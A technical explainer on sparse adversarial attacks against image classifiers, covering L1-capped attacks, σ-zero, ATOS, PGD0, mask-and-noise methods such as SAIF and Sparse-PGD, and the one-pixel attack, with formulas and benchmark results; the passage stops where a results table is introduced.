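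Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They fixed the L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any one colour value. They then lowered the cap to find the smallest one at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate. They tested three L1 attacks (APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1) on six combinations of dataset and undefended network, for 18 settings in all.

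The effective support, $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, measures how widely an attack spreads its changes. It is 600 for a perturbation that changes 600 values by the same amount, but if a few large changes dominate, it is close to the number of those large changes.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Tightest cap (of 255) | Success without cap | Success with cap | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
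| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 146% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 46% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 743% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 8 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 96% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 4 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 649% |

In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less met the 95% criterion, and the median attack kept 97% of its success. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective support nearly tripled. On ImageNet with a cap of 4/255, an attack that uses its full L1 budget of 20 must change at least 1,275 colour values, compared with as few as 20 without the cap. The L1 attacks concentrated their changes when there was no cap, but most of their success didn't depend on that concentration.

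A cap could make perturbations look more spread out because the attack uses less of its budget. Shirian and colleagues therefore reran the uncapped attacks with budgets equal to what the capped ones had used, and the two kinds of perturbation still differed in structure. In the last row of the table, the success rate was higher with the cap. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed available solutions, which means that such success rates depend on the optimiser as well as the network.

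The attack also has to enforce the cap during the search. Clipping only the finished perturbation gave a success rate up to 88 percentage points lower than enforcing the cap at every step, because the attack cannot make up elsewhere for what clipping removes. Adversarially trained networks varied more in how they responded to a cap, so no single value suits every test.

The L1 and L2 norms are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of the ℓp norm. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) ran attacks for values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They tested nine convolutional and transformer architectures on four image datasets. For each combination, they adjusted the attack strength until accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, so that they compared equally damaging perturbations.

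They argued that because tiny changes are invisible, a measure should reflect how unevenly an attack distributes its changes rather than how many pixels it changes. One of their two measures, the Hoyer measure, is 0 when an attack changes every pixel equally and 1 when it changes only one pixel. If an attack changes 600 of 10,000 pixels by 0.5 each, the L0 norm (the number of changed pixels) is 600 and the Hoyer measure is 0.76. Adding a change of 0.0001 to each remaining pixel raises the L0 norm to 10,000, but the Hoyer measure stays at 0.76.

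Duhme and colleagues also measured smoothness, meaning how gradually a perturbation varies across the image. They found the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness at values of p between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on the network and the dataset. This gives an attacker who wants both properties a reason not to use L1 by default. It doesn't show that perturbations made with these norms change fewer pixels than those made with L1, and a perturbation that scores well on these measures could still exceed any pixel budget.

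### σ-zero: a smooth version of the count

The L1 norm charges a change of 0.5 fifty times as much as a change of 0.01, although both count as one. A closer substitute should level off, so that enlarging an already large change costs almost nothing. Cinà and colleagues use

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

where σ is a small positive constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and approaches 1 as the change grows. The constant determines how quickly this happens:

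| Change to one colour value | True count | Term with σ = 0.1 | Term with σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.1 adds very little to the sum. With σ = 0.001, the same change counts almost fully, but a change of 0.01 still gets less than a tenth of its true weight. A term reaches one half when the change equals the square root of σ, which is 0.32 for σ = 0.1 and 0.03 for σ = 0.001.

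The slope of each term is $2\delta_i\sigma/(\delta_i^2+\sigma)^2$. With σ = 0.001, it is steepest at a change of about 0.018, or five brightness levels, where it is more than a thousand times as steep as at 0.5. Minimising the sum therefore shrinks small changes and hardly affects large ones. But the slope also approaches zero as the change does, so gradient descent makes small changes smaller without removing them completely, whereas the slope of the L1 norm stays the same size as a change shrinks.

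σ-zero, the attack built on this formula, adds the smooth count, divided by the number of colour values, to a margin loss. The loss is at least 1 while the network still gives the correct label, and exactly 0 once it doesn't. The optimiser thus switches between fooling the network and reducing the count, and doesn't need a search for a constant to balance the two, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Starting from an unchanged image, each iteration has five steps:

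1. Compute the gradient of the combined objective.
2. Divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to the valid range.
4. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ.
5. Reduce the step size, which starts at 1. Raise τ slightly if the image now fools the network, and lower it slightly if it doesn't.

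The attack keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changed values. Its first iteration resembles ranking values by the slope of the loss, because the smooth count has no slope at an unchanged image and the gradient comes from the loss alone. With the initial threshold of 0.3, only values whose slope is at least 30% of the steepest can remain in the perturbation. Later iterations can restore a value that the threshold removed if its next step is large enough, whereas greedy attacks that discard pixels never restore them.

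Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 networks, using the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted changed colour values, not pixels, so five changed values may span two to five pixels. The table gives the median number of changed values and the mean time per image for four attacks, each run for 1,000 iterations. The Brendel-Bethge attack here starts from an image the network already misclassifies. FMN is a fast attack designed for several norms, and EAD minimises a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms.

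| Network | σ-zero | Brendel-Bethge | FMN | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 11 (0.7 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 26 (0.6 s) | 90 (1.9 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 (0.4 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 52 (0.2 s) | 800 (0.9 s) |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 5 (1.2 s) | 7 (232 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 460 (4.1 s) |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against L∞ attacks | 23 (5.7 s) | 31 (178 s) | 58 (4.3 s) | 572 (11.4 s) |

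All four attacks succeeded on every image when the number of changes had no limit. σ-zero found the smallest perturbations and took far less time than its closest rival. EAD, an L1 attack, changed 460 values on the undefended ResNet-18, which is only 0.3% of the image but about ninety times as many as necessary.

The tests included images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which lowered the medians because each of these images counts as a success with zero changes. The ResNet-18 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet images. This makes the figures hard to compare with those for GreedyFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the attacks tested, which all had the same advantage.

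Cinà and colleagues also compared attacks under a fixed budget. With a budget of 100 colour values on ImageNet, σ-zero fooled the undefended ResNet-18 on 99.7% of images, while the better of two versions of Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD reached 95.4%. On the transformer, the figures were 78.8% and 66.3%. But one version of Sparse-PGD did slightly better than σ-zero on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks.

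When Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack, the threshold in step 4 mattered most. Without it, the median perturbation on two CIFAR-10 networks changed between 3,004 and 3,070 of the 3,072 colour values, compared with 32 and 20 for the full attack. A fixed threshold worked almost as well as an adaptive one, with medians of 32 and 21. Skipping the normalisation in step 2 roughly doubled the number of changed values.

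The exact shape of the smooth count matters much less. As σ varied from 0.1 to 0.0000001, the median stayed between 12 and 14 on one CIFAR-10 network and between 5 and 7 on an ImageNet network. The optimiser uses the smooth count to determine which changes to shrink, but the threshold produces the zeros.

### An exact substitute for the count

Kanzow and Weiß reproduce the count exactly by adding a variable $y_i \geq 0$ for each entry $\delta_i$ of the perturbation and requiring at least one of the two to be zero. The objective includes a term such as $\rho\, y_i(y_i - 2)$, where ρ is the penalty for each changed entry. This term has its minimum, −ρ, at $y_i = 1$. If an entry is unchanged, $y_i$ can take that value, but if the entry is changed, $y_i$ must be zero, which makes the term zero. The minimum of the sum of these terms therefore rises by exactly ρ for every changed entry, however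 small the change.

The rule that either $\delta_i$ or $y_i$ must be zero is hard for an optimiser to handle. Kanzow and Weiß replace it with a penalty, $\alpha|\delta_i|y_i$, and increase $\alpha$ in stages. They call the penalty exact because they prove that, under conditions on the constraints, a finite $\alpha$ is enough to make each local minimum of the original problem a local minimum of the penalised one. The smooth count in σ-zero, by contrast, equals the true count only in the limit as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

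Solving for the best $y_i$ shows what the penalty does to a single entry. With ρ = 1, the cost of a change is

$$1 - \max\left(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{\alpha|\delta_i|}{2}\right)^2$$

With α = 20, the penalty is 0.19 for a change of 0.01 and exactly 1 for any change of 0.1 or more. Near zero the penalty rises with slope α, so it pushes even the smallest changes towards zero, as the L1 norm does. For large changes it is flat, like the pixel count. But the function has a sharp corner at zero, where ordinary gradient steps don't work well, so Kanzow and Weiß use specialised solvers.

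On 100 random problems from dictionary learning, where the aim is to rebuild a table of data from a few stored patterns, the better of their two solvers found the best solution about 90% of the time, while a standard method based on the L1 norm never found it. They also applied the approach to the first 100 MNIST training digits and a small convolutional network. For each digit, they increased the weight of the attack's loss relative to the pixel count until the label changed. Grey digits of 784 pixels are a much easier problem than photographs, so this experiment doesn't show whether the method is practical on ImageNet, where the partner variables double an already large number of unknowns.

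### ATOS: counting groups instead of values

σ-zero treats the three colour values of a pixel as unrelated. It therefore has no reason to prefer three changes in one pixel to three changes in different pixels, even though the first uses a third of the pixel budget. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, address this with an attack called ATOS, short for Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity. Its penalty adds up one term per group $G$ of colour values:

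$$\sum_G \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in G} \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

A group with no changes contributes 0. When σ is small, a group with any sizeable change contributes almost 1, and further changes within it add very little. If each pixel is a group, three changes of 0.3 contribute about 1 in total when they are in the same pixel and about 3 when they are in three different pixels. If each colour value is its own group, the total is about 3 in both cases.

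The groups can also be overlapping windows. With windows of 4 by 4 pixels at every position, a pixel away from the edge belongs to 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels activates 32 windows, while changing two neighbours activates only 20, because they share 12. The penalty therefore favours connected patches of changes, and the attacker doesn't have to choose where they go.

ATOS starts with a σ large enough to make the penalty convex. At that value, the penalty behaves much like a squared L2 norm and spreads the changes widely. ATOS then reduces σ after every 200 iterations, usually by half, so that the penalty moves gradually towards a true count. The penalty stops being convex along the way, and Heshmati and colleagues shrink the step size in proportion to σ² to keep the optimisation stable. They prove that the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but this doesn't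 guarantee the smallest possible set of pixels.

Like σ-zero, ATOS has no separate mask to record which pixels are in use, so it produces exact zeros by rounding the finished image to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. This removes any change smaller than half a level. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack gives more weight to the loss and starts again.

Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS succeeded on every image they attacked in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When it grouped colour values by pixel, it changed fewer pixels than the other attacks except in one of the hardest targeted tests, where the attack that changed fewer didn't succeed on every image. Attacks that counted colour values separately changed fewer values but more pixels. An attack should therefore minimise the number of changes in the same unit as its budget, whether that is pixels or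 colour values.

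## Optimising a mask and its noise together

The penalties described so far reduce the number of changed pixels but do not fix it in advance. An attacker limited to k pixels can instead take ordinary gradient steps and cut the perturbation back to k pixels after each one. Croce and Hein (2019) built an attack of this kind, PGD0, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*.

### PGD0: a gradient step and a cut

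Each iteration of PGD0 moves the image along the gradient and then applies a projection $P_k$:

$$z = x^s + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x^s, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^s, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{s+1} = P_k(z)$$

PGD0 divides the gradient by its L1 norm, so the absolute changes in one step add up to η. This keeps the gradient's proportions, so pixels with larger gradients change more. Dense PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which would change every pixel by the same amount and give PGD0 no basis for ranking them.

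The projection returns the valid image nearest to $z$ that differs from the original in at most k pixels. It first clips every colour value of $z$ to the range from 0 to 1, which gives $z^*$. It then computes a gain for each pixel $i$, adding over the three colour values $j$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_j (z_{ij} - x_{ij})^2 - \sum_j (z_{ij} - z^*_{ij})^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image. The k pixels with the largest gains keep their new values, and the rest return to their original ones. If nothing needs clipping, the second sum is zero and the rule keeps the k largest changes. A white pixel that the step pushes from 1 to 1.5 has a gain of 0, because it can't get any brighter.

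This projection is exact and fast, but gradient attacks under a pixel budget still tend to keep the first pixels they choose. Take two grey pixels, A and B, which can each brighten by up to 0.6, with a budget of one pixel and η = 0.42. Brightening A by $a$ raises the loss by $1.2a - a^2$, which levels off at 0.36. Brightening B by $b$ raises it by $0.9b$, which reaches 0.54. B is the better choice, but the loss rises faster for A at the start.

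| Step | Slope of A | Slope of B | Total change proposed for A | Total change proposed for B | Pixel kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.18 | A |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | A |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.30 | A |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.37 | A |

From step 2 onwards, B has the steeper slope, but each cut resets B's change to zero, while A keeps its accumulated change. A single step can move B by at most 0.42, and A settles near 0.6, so the attack never switches from A to B.

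A larger step would avoid this problem. With η = 1, the second step would propose a change of 0.94 for B, and the projection would keep B. Researchers do run PGD0 with very large steps. Zhong and Liu set η to about 471 on CIFAR-10, an average of 0.15 for each of the 3,072 colour values. But steps this large probably move the steepest pixels straight to the end of their range, where the slope used to select them may no longer hold.

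PGD0 still performed well for its running time. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured 0.19 seconds per image for one pixel budget, against 1.0 seconds for SparseFool and 283 seconds for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. By changing ten pixels, PGD0 reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 88% to 7.0%, while SparseFool reduced it to 57.0%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, however, PGD0 with 100 pixels fooled the network on only 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) also objects that the attacker must fix the number of pixels beforehand, which can mean changing more than necessary.

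### Splitting the perturbation

The trap arises because one array records both which pixels the attack changes and by how much. Removing a pixel from the perturbation therefore also discards the change the attacker had worked out for it. Later attacks use two arrays:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each pixel the attack changes and a 0 for every other pixel. The array $p$ contains noise values for all the pixels, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the noise has no effect on the image, but its value remains in $p$. In the example above, the attacker could store a noise value of 0.6 for B while A is in the mask, and then compare the two pixels at full strength.

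Separating the mask from the noise also changes what a sparsity penalty does. An L1 penalty on δ grows with the size of each pixel's change, so it weakens the changes that fool the network. An L1 penalty on a mask of zeros and ones adds 1 for each selected pixel, whether the noise there is 0.05 or 0.9. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021), which trains a network to generate sparse perturbations, says it uses two arrays so that the penalty makes the mask sparse without interfering with the size of the noise.

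This advantage disappears if the mask can take values between 0 and 1. A change of 0.5 can come from noise of 0.5 and a mask entry of 1, or from noise of 1 and a mask entry of 0.5, and the second has the smaller penalty. If the noise can be as large as ε, the smallest mask entry that can produce a change $\delta_i$ is $|\delta_i|/\varepsilon$. The sum of the mask is then the L1 norm of δ divided by ε, which is the penalty that the split was meant to avoid. But gradient descent can't work directly on a mask that contains only zeros and ones. Each of the attacks below handles this conflict differently.

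### SAPF: an integer programme

In *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2020) treat the task as a mixed integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and others can take any value. The mask entries must be 0 or 1, a limit on their sum enforces the budget, and the noise values are continuous. Their attack, SAPF, optimises the mask and the noise together.

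To solve the problem, they turn it into an equivalent continuous one with a method called ℓp-box ADMM. An entry between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, and only 0 and 1 are exactly that far away. A mask of $n$ entries is therefore binary if and only if it meets two continuous conditions:

$$0 \leq m_i \leq 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \left(m_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{n}{4}$$

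For a mask with two entries, the first condition describes a square and the second a circle through its corners, so only the corners satisfy both. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, handles such conditions separately. It keeps a copy of the mask for each condition, adjusts the copies in turn and penalises differences between them until they match.

The split also lets an attacker add constraints to either array. Fan and colleagues mention selecting pixels in groups and making the noise less visible.

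Other researchers had trouble running SAPF. In *AutoAdversary*'s tests, it took 396 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and the official code didn't converge on ImageNet. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) report that it failed at every setting they tried. Both groups were promoting rival attacks, but they had similar difficulties. For ImageNet, *AutoAdversary* cites the SAPF paper's figure of 37,275 changed colour values, about 14% of those in a 299 by 299 pixel image, although the changes were small.

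### AutoAdversary: a mask borrowed from pruning

Pruning makes a neural network smaller by removing the parts that contribute least. The attack in *AutoAdversary* adapts a pruning method that learns what to remove during training, and treats the colour values of the perturbation as the parts to prune. The mask is

$$m = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha \cdot H(p))$$

where $H$ is a small neural network, the encoder, that reads the noise and gives each colour value a score. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns any score $u$ into a number between 0 and 1. The factor α determines how sharply it does so. With α = 0.1, scores of 0.2 and −0.2 give mask entries of 0.505 and 0.495, so every value is about half selected and the attack can still change its mind. With α = 100, the same scores give entries of almost exactly 1 and 0. On CIFAR-10, the attack raises α from 0.1 to 100 as it runs. If α were high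 from the beginning, the encoder's random starting weights would fix the choice of pixels before the attack had learnt anything.

The attack minimises the classifier's loss for the target label plus $\lambda$ times the average mask entry. At every step, it recomputes $\lambda$ as a constant plus a term proportional to the share of mask entries above 0.5. The penalty is therefore stronger when more entries exceed 0.5, and once the mask is sparse, the attack mainly reduces the classifier's loss. Because the mask controls sparsity, the attack can update the noise as a standard dense attack would, with signed gradient steps, momentum and a magnitude limit. It trains a new encoder for every image.

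The researchers tested the argument for splitting the perturbation with an ablation, removing parts of the attack. They used targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255.

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Colour values changed, of 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attack | 100% | 3,032 |
| Dense attack restricted to random values | 23.4% | 983 |
| L1 penalty on the perturbation | 96.2% | 2,435 |
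| L1 penalty on the mask, no encoder | 91.8% | 463 |
| L1 penalty on the mask, with encoder | 100% | 320 |

Putting the penalty on the perturbation left 79% of the values changed. Moving it to the mask reduced this to 15%, though the attack succeeded somewhat less often. The first penalty shrinks values towards zero but not necessarily to zero, so part of the improvement may come from the sharpened sigmoid rather than from separating the mask from the noise. Without the encoder, the sigmoid acts on the noise and selects only positive values, so the attack can only brighten pixels. Adding the encoder removes this restriction. The encoder's design made little difference, as three architectures changed between 320 and 346 values.

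The encoder makes AutoAdversary slow on small images but less sensitive to image size. Its time per image rose from 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 to 127 on ImageNet, while GreedyFool's rose from 2 to 99. On ImageNet, with the same limit on magnitude, AutoAdversary reached its target on every image by changing 5,592 colour values on average, while GreedyFool changed 12,455. The standard version of AutoAdversary doesn't fix the number of changed pixels in advance, so that number depends on how the attacker sets the penalty.

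### SAIF: Frank-Wolfe steps on a soft mask

SAIF, an attack by Imtiaz and colleagues, allows mask entries between 0 and 1, limits their sum to k, and limits the magnitude of the noise to ε. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, the algorithm makes a linear approximation of the loss, finds the best point in the allowed set under that approximation, and moves part of the way there. Because the allowed set is convex, every new point stays inside it and no projection is needed.

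Both of these best points are easy to find. For the mask, it has a 1 at the k entries where the gradient promises the largest fall in the attacker's loss, and 0 elsewhere. For the noise, it has every value at ε or −ε, whichever lowers the loss. The fraction of the way that SAIF moves is

$$\eta_t = \frac{1}{2^{r_t}\sqrt{t+1}}$$

where $t$ is the step number. SAIF increases the whole number $r_t$, which halves the move each time, until the loss improves.

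Suppose k = 2 and the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), but the gradient now favours the second and third entries. The best point is (0, 1, 1, 0), and moving halfway there gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The first entry shrinks gradually as the third grows, which PGD0's cut does not allow. The mask still sums to 2, but three entries are non-zero, so the limit on the sum doesn't limit the number of pixels changed to k. With noise of up to ε, the soft mask permits any perturbation whose absolute changes add up to at most kε, with none larger than ε. This is an L1 budget with a cap on each change, the combination that Shirian and colleagues tested with other attacks. SAIF gets its sparsity from the Frank-Wolfe steps, which always move towards masks with at most k non-zero entries.

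On 5,000 ImageNet images with random targets and no effective limit on the size of the changes, SAIF made Inception-v3 predict the target label for 84.0% of images with 200 colour values changed and for all of them with 600. The attack from the homotopy paper reached 18.2% and 91.0%, and GreedyFool 1.2% and 19.4%. GreedyFool's figures are low largely because this test counts colour values rather than pixels. Dong and colleagues had reported 15.5% for 200 pixels, which contain 600 colour values, so the two tests roughly agree. The homotopy attack scored 0% on a ResNet-50 at every setting, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

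An attack that uses faint noise must change many more colour values to succeed. When each change was limited to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, SAIF succeeded on 14.3% of images with 1,000 colour values and on 90.3% with 3,000.

### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu took the split from SAIF but kept a strictly binary mask. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, has one mask entry per pixel, shared by its three colour values, so the mask counts pixels directly. The attacker solves

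$$\max_{p,\,m} L(x + p \odot m,\; y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \leq k, \quad 0 \leq x + p \leq 1$$

A binary mask can't change gradually, so the attack also keeps a continuous stand-in, $\tilde m$, with one real number per pixel. The stand-in acts as a running score, and the pixels with the k highest scores form the mask. After drawing random starting values for $p$ and $\tilde m$, each iteration has five steps:

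1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, $\nabla_\delta L$, at the current image.
2. Update the noise with a signed step and clip it so that the image stays valid: $p \leftarrow \Pi(p + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_p))$.
3. Update the stand-in with a step of fixed length: $\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\, g_{\tilde m} / \|g_{\tilde m}\|_2$.
4. Apply the sigmoid function σ to the stand-in, then set the mask to 1 at the k largest entries and to 0 elsewhere.
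5. Stop if the image fools the network. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw a new random stand-in.

The noise needs no sparsity constraint of its own, so the signed step from dense PGD works well for it. For the mask, the gradient is

$$g_{\tilde m} = \nabla_\delta L \odot p \odot \sigma'(\tilde m)$$

with the products added up over a pixel's three colour values. The first two factors estimate how much the loss would rise if the pixel's noise took effect. Carlini and Wagner used a similar product to decide which pixels to drop, but here it also covers pixels outside the mask. The third factor is the slope of the sigmoid, 0.25 at a score of 0 and less than 0.007 at a score of 5, so extreme scores change slowly. The sigmoid doesn't affect which pixels are in the mask, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

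The formula leaves out the selection of the k largest entries. A tiny change in the scores usually doesn't alter their order, so the true derivative of the mask is zero almost everywhere and the attack can't use it to update the scores. Zhong and Liu therefore apply the selection when they build the image but ignore it when they compute the gradient. If the whole gradient is almost zero, the attack skips step 3, because dividing by such a small number would make the scores very large.

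The attack has two versions, which use different gradients $g_p$ to update the noise. The projected version uses $\nabla_\delta L \odot m$, which is zero outside the mask, so it updates the noise only at the k selected pixels. The unprojected version uses $\nabla_\delta L \odot \sigma(\tilde m)$, which covers every pixel. Because the sigmoid is always positive and step 2 uses only the sign of $g_p$, this update is an ordinary dense PGD step. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at exploiting the current mask and the unprojected one as better at exploring alternatives.

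The random restart in step 5 deals with stalling. The mask changes only when two scores swap places, so the stand-in can change for many iterations without affecting the image. The restart replaces the scores but keeps the noise.

### One iteration on four pixels

This example uses an image of four grey pixels with a budget of two. The noise step is α = 0.25, as in Zhong and Liu. They set β to 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels, which gives 0.5 here. The pixel values are illustrative.

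| Pixel | Brightness | Noise | Stand-in | Gradient | New stand-in | New noise, projected | New noise, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.65 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A and B have the highest scores, so they form the current mask, and the image shows A brightened by 0.4 and B by 0.5. The gradient times the noise is 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B, 1.2 for C and −0.75 for D. The attack multiplies these products by the slopes of the sigmoid, which are all close to 0.24, and scales the result to a length of 0.5. This changes the scores by 0.13, 0.03, 0.41 and −0.25. C overtakes B, so the new mask contains A and C.

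C enters the mask with its full noise of 0.6. Under PGD0, C would have started from zero and needed a single step larger than the 0.5 that B had already accumulated.

Pixel D shows the difference between the two versions. It has the second-steepest slope, but its noise darkens the pixel when brightening it would raise the loss, so its score falls. The projected version leaves this noise unchanged because D is outside the mask. The unprojected version moves it to −0.25. If the gradient keeps its sign, two more such steps will make the noise brighten the pixel, and D's score can then rise.

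### Which parts of Sparse-PGD matter

Zhong and Liu started from PGD0 without restarts and added the parts of the projected version one at a time. They allowed the attack to change up to 20 pixels per image and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network trained with Fast-EG, a method for defending against L1 attacks.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| With separate mask and noise | 58.0% |
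| With the continuous stand-in as well | 33.9% |
| With random restarts of the stand-in as well | 18.1% |

On its own, splitting the perturbation into a mask and its noise made the attack weaker. It helps only when the attacker also has a good way to search for the mask. The stand-in provides one by accumulating evidence about each pixel over many iterations, including pixels not currently in use.

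The settings mattered much less. Robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6% as the noise step varied from 1/16 to 1, and between 18.1% and 21.0% as the mask step varied over a similar range. Waiting ten iterations instead of one before a restart changed robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### The attacks compared at 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu also compared Sparse-PGD with three earlier gradient attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with a budget of 20 pixels, for five networks. None of them were trained against sparse attacks, but four were adversarially trained against L∞, L2 or L1 attacks.

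| Network | No attack | SparseFool | SAIF | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.9 | 17.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against L∞ (PORT) | 84.6 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 14.6 |
| Trained against L2 (PORT) | 89.8 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Trained against L1 (l1-APGD) | 80.7 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
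| Trained against L1 (Fast-EG) | 76.2 | 60.8 | 50.0 | 37.1 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

When tested only with SparseFool, the l1-APGD network appears to have 65.4% robust accuracy, but its true robust accuracy is at most 17.9%. On the undefended network, the better attacks perform almost equally well with 20 pixels, because that is more than enough to fool it. With ten pixels, PGD0 left 11.5% of the undefended network's answers correct, compared with 7.7% for the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD and 0.5% for the projected version.

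Every attack used the same networks, images and pixel budget. Zhong and Liu ran each one for 10,000 iterations or until its results stopped improving, and never for fewer iterations than its default, but the amount of computation still differed. PGD0 ran once without a target and once for each of the nine wrong labels, with five restarts of 300 steps each time, or up to 15,000 steps per image. SAIF had the same ten goals with 300 steps each, or 3,000 in total. Each version of Sparse-PGD had up to 10,000 steps, fewer than PGD0, so a lack of steps doesn't explain why PGD0 lost.

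SparseFool was at a disadvantage because it has no pixel budget. Zhong and Liu cut its finished perturbations down to 20 pixels and note that this makes such attacks much weaker. The results in its column are therefore weak evidence of how well SparseFool does the task it was designed for.

SAIF succeeded in Imtiaz and colleagues' ImageNet tests, which used undefended networks, but Zhong and Liu say that it gets stuck on poor solutions and does badly against adversarially trained ones. The difference in networks may explain the conflicting results, and Zhong and Liu's test on an undefended network supports this explanation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 200 pixels, SAIF left a robust accuracy of 0.6%, close to the 0.2% and 0.4% left by the two versions of Sparse-PGD.

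Zhong and Liu developed Sparse-PGD, the winning attack, and chose the settings for all the others, which usually favours the researchers' own method. Tuning of Sparse-PGD doesn't explain the gap, since even its worst step size left the Fast-EG network with 21.0% robust accuracy, against 37.1% for PGD0. Better settings for PGD0 or SAIF might still narrow it. Cinà and colleagues also found Sparse-PGD competitive in tests of their own attack, σ-zero.

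The lowest figure in each row is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, left 8.5% of images correctly classified on the network trained against L∞ attacks, fewer than either version of Sparse-PGD did.

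## Finding the pixels without gradients

In a query attack, the attacker can't compute which pixels matter and has to find out by trying them. Under a pixel budget, this is less of a handicap than one might expect. Sparse-RS, a query attack that uses random search, beat Sparse-PGD on one CIFAR-10 network, and in its original tests it outperformed most gradient attacks of its time.

### The one-pixel attack

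Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the budget to a single pixel. They describe each candidate attack with five numbers, which are the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. Differential evolution, an optimiser that needs no derivatives, then improves a population of candidates:

1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
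2. For each candidate, create a child from three randomly chosen candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$. The usual formula is $a + 0.5(b - c)$, applied to all five numbers. (The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus.)
3. Query the network with the child's image. The child replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 rounds, and stop early once the target's probability exceeds 50%.

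If $a$ changes the pixel at (10, 12), $b$ the one at (20, 8) and $c$ the one at (16, 4), the child changes the pixel at (12, 14). The steps are long while the candidates are scattered over the image and become shorter as the candidates cluster. Each child can replace only its own parent, which keeps the population varied. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Su and colleagues minimised the probability of the correct class instead.

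The table shows how often one pixel changed the label to any wrong class.

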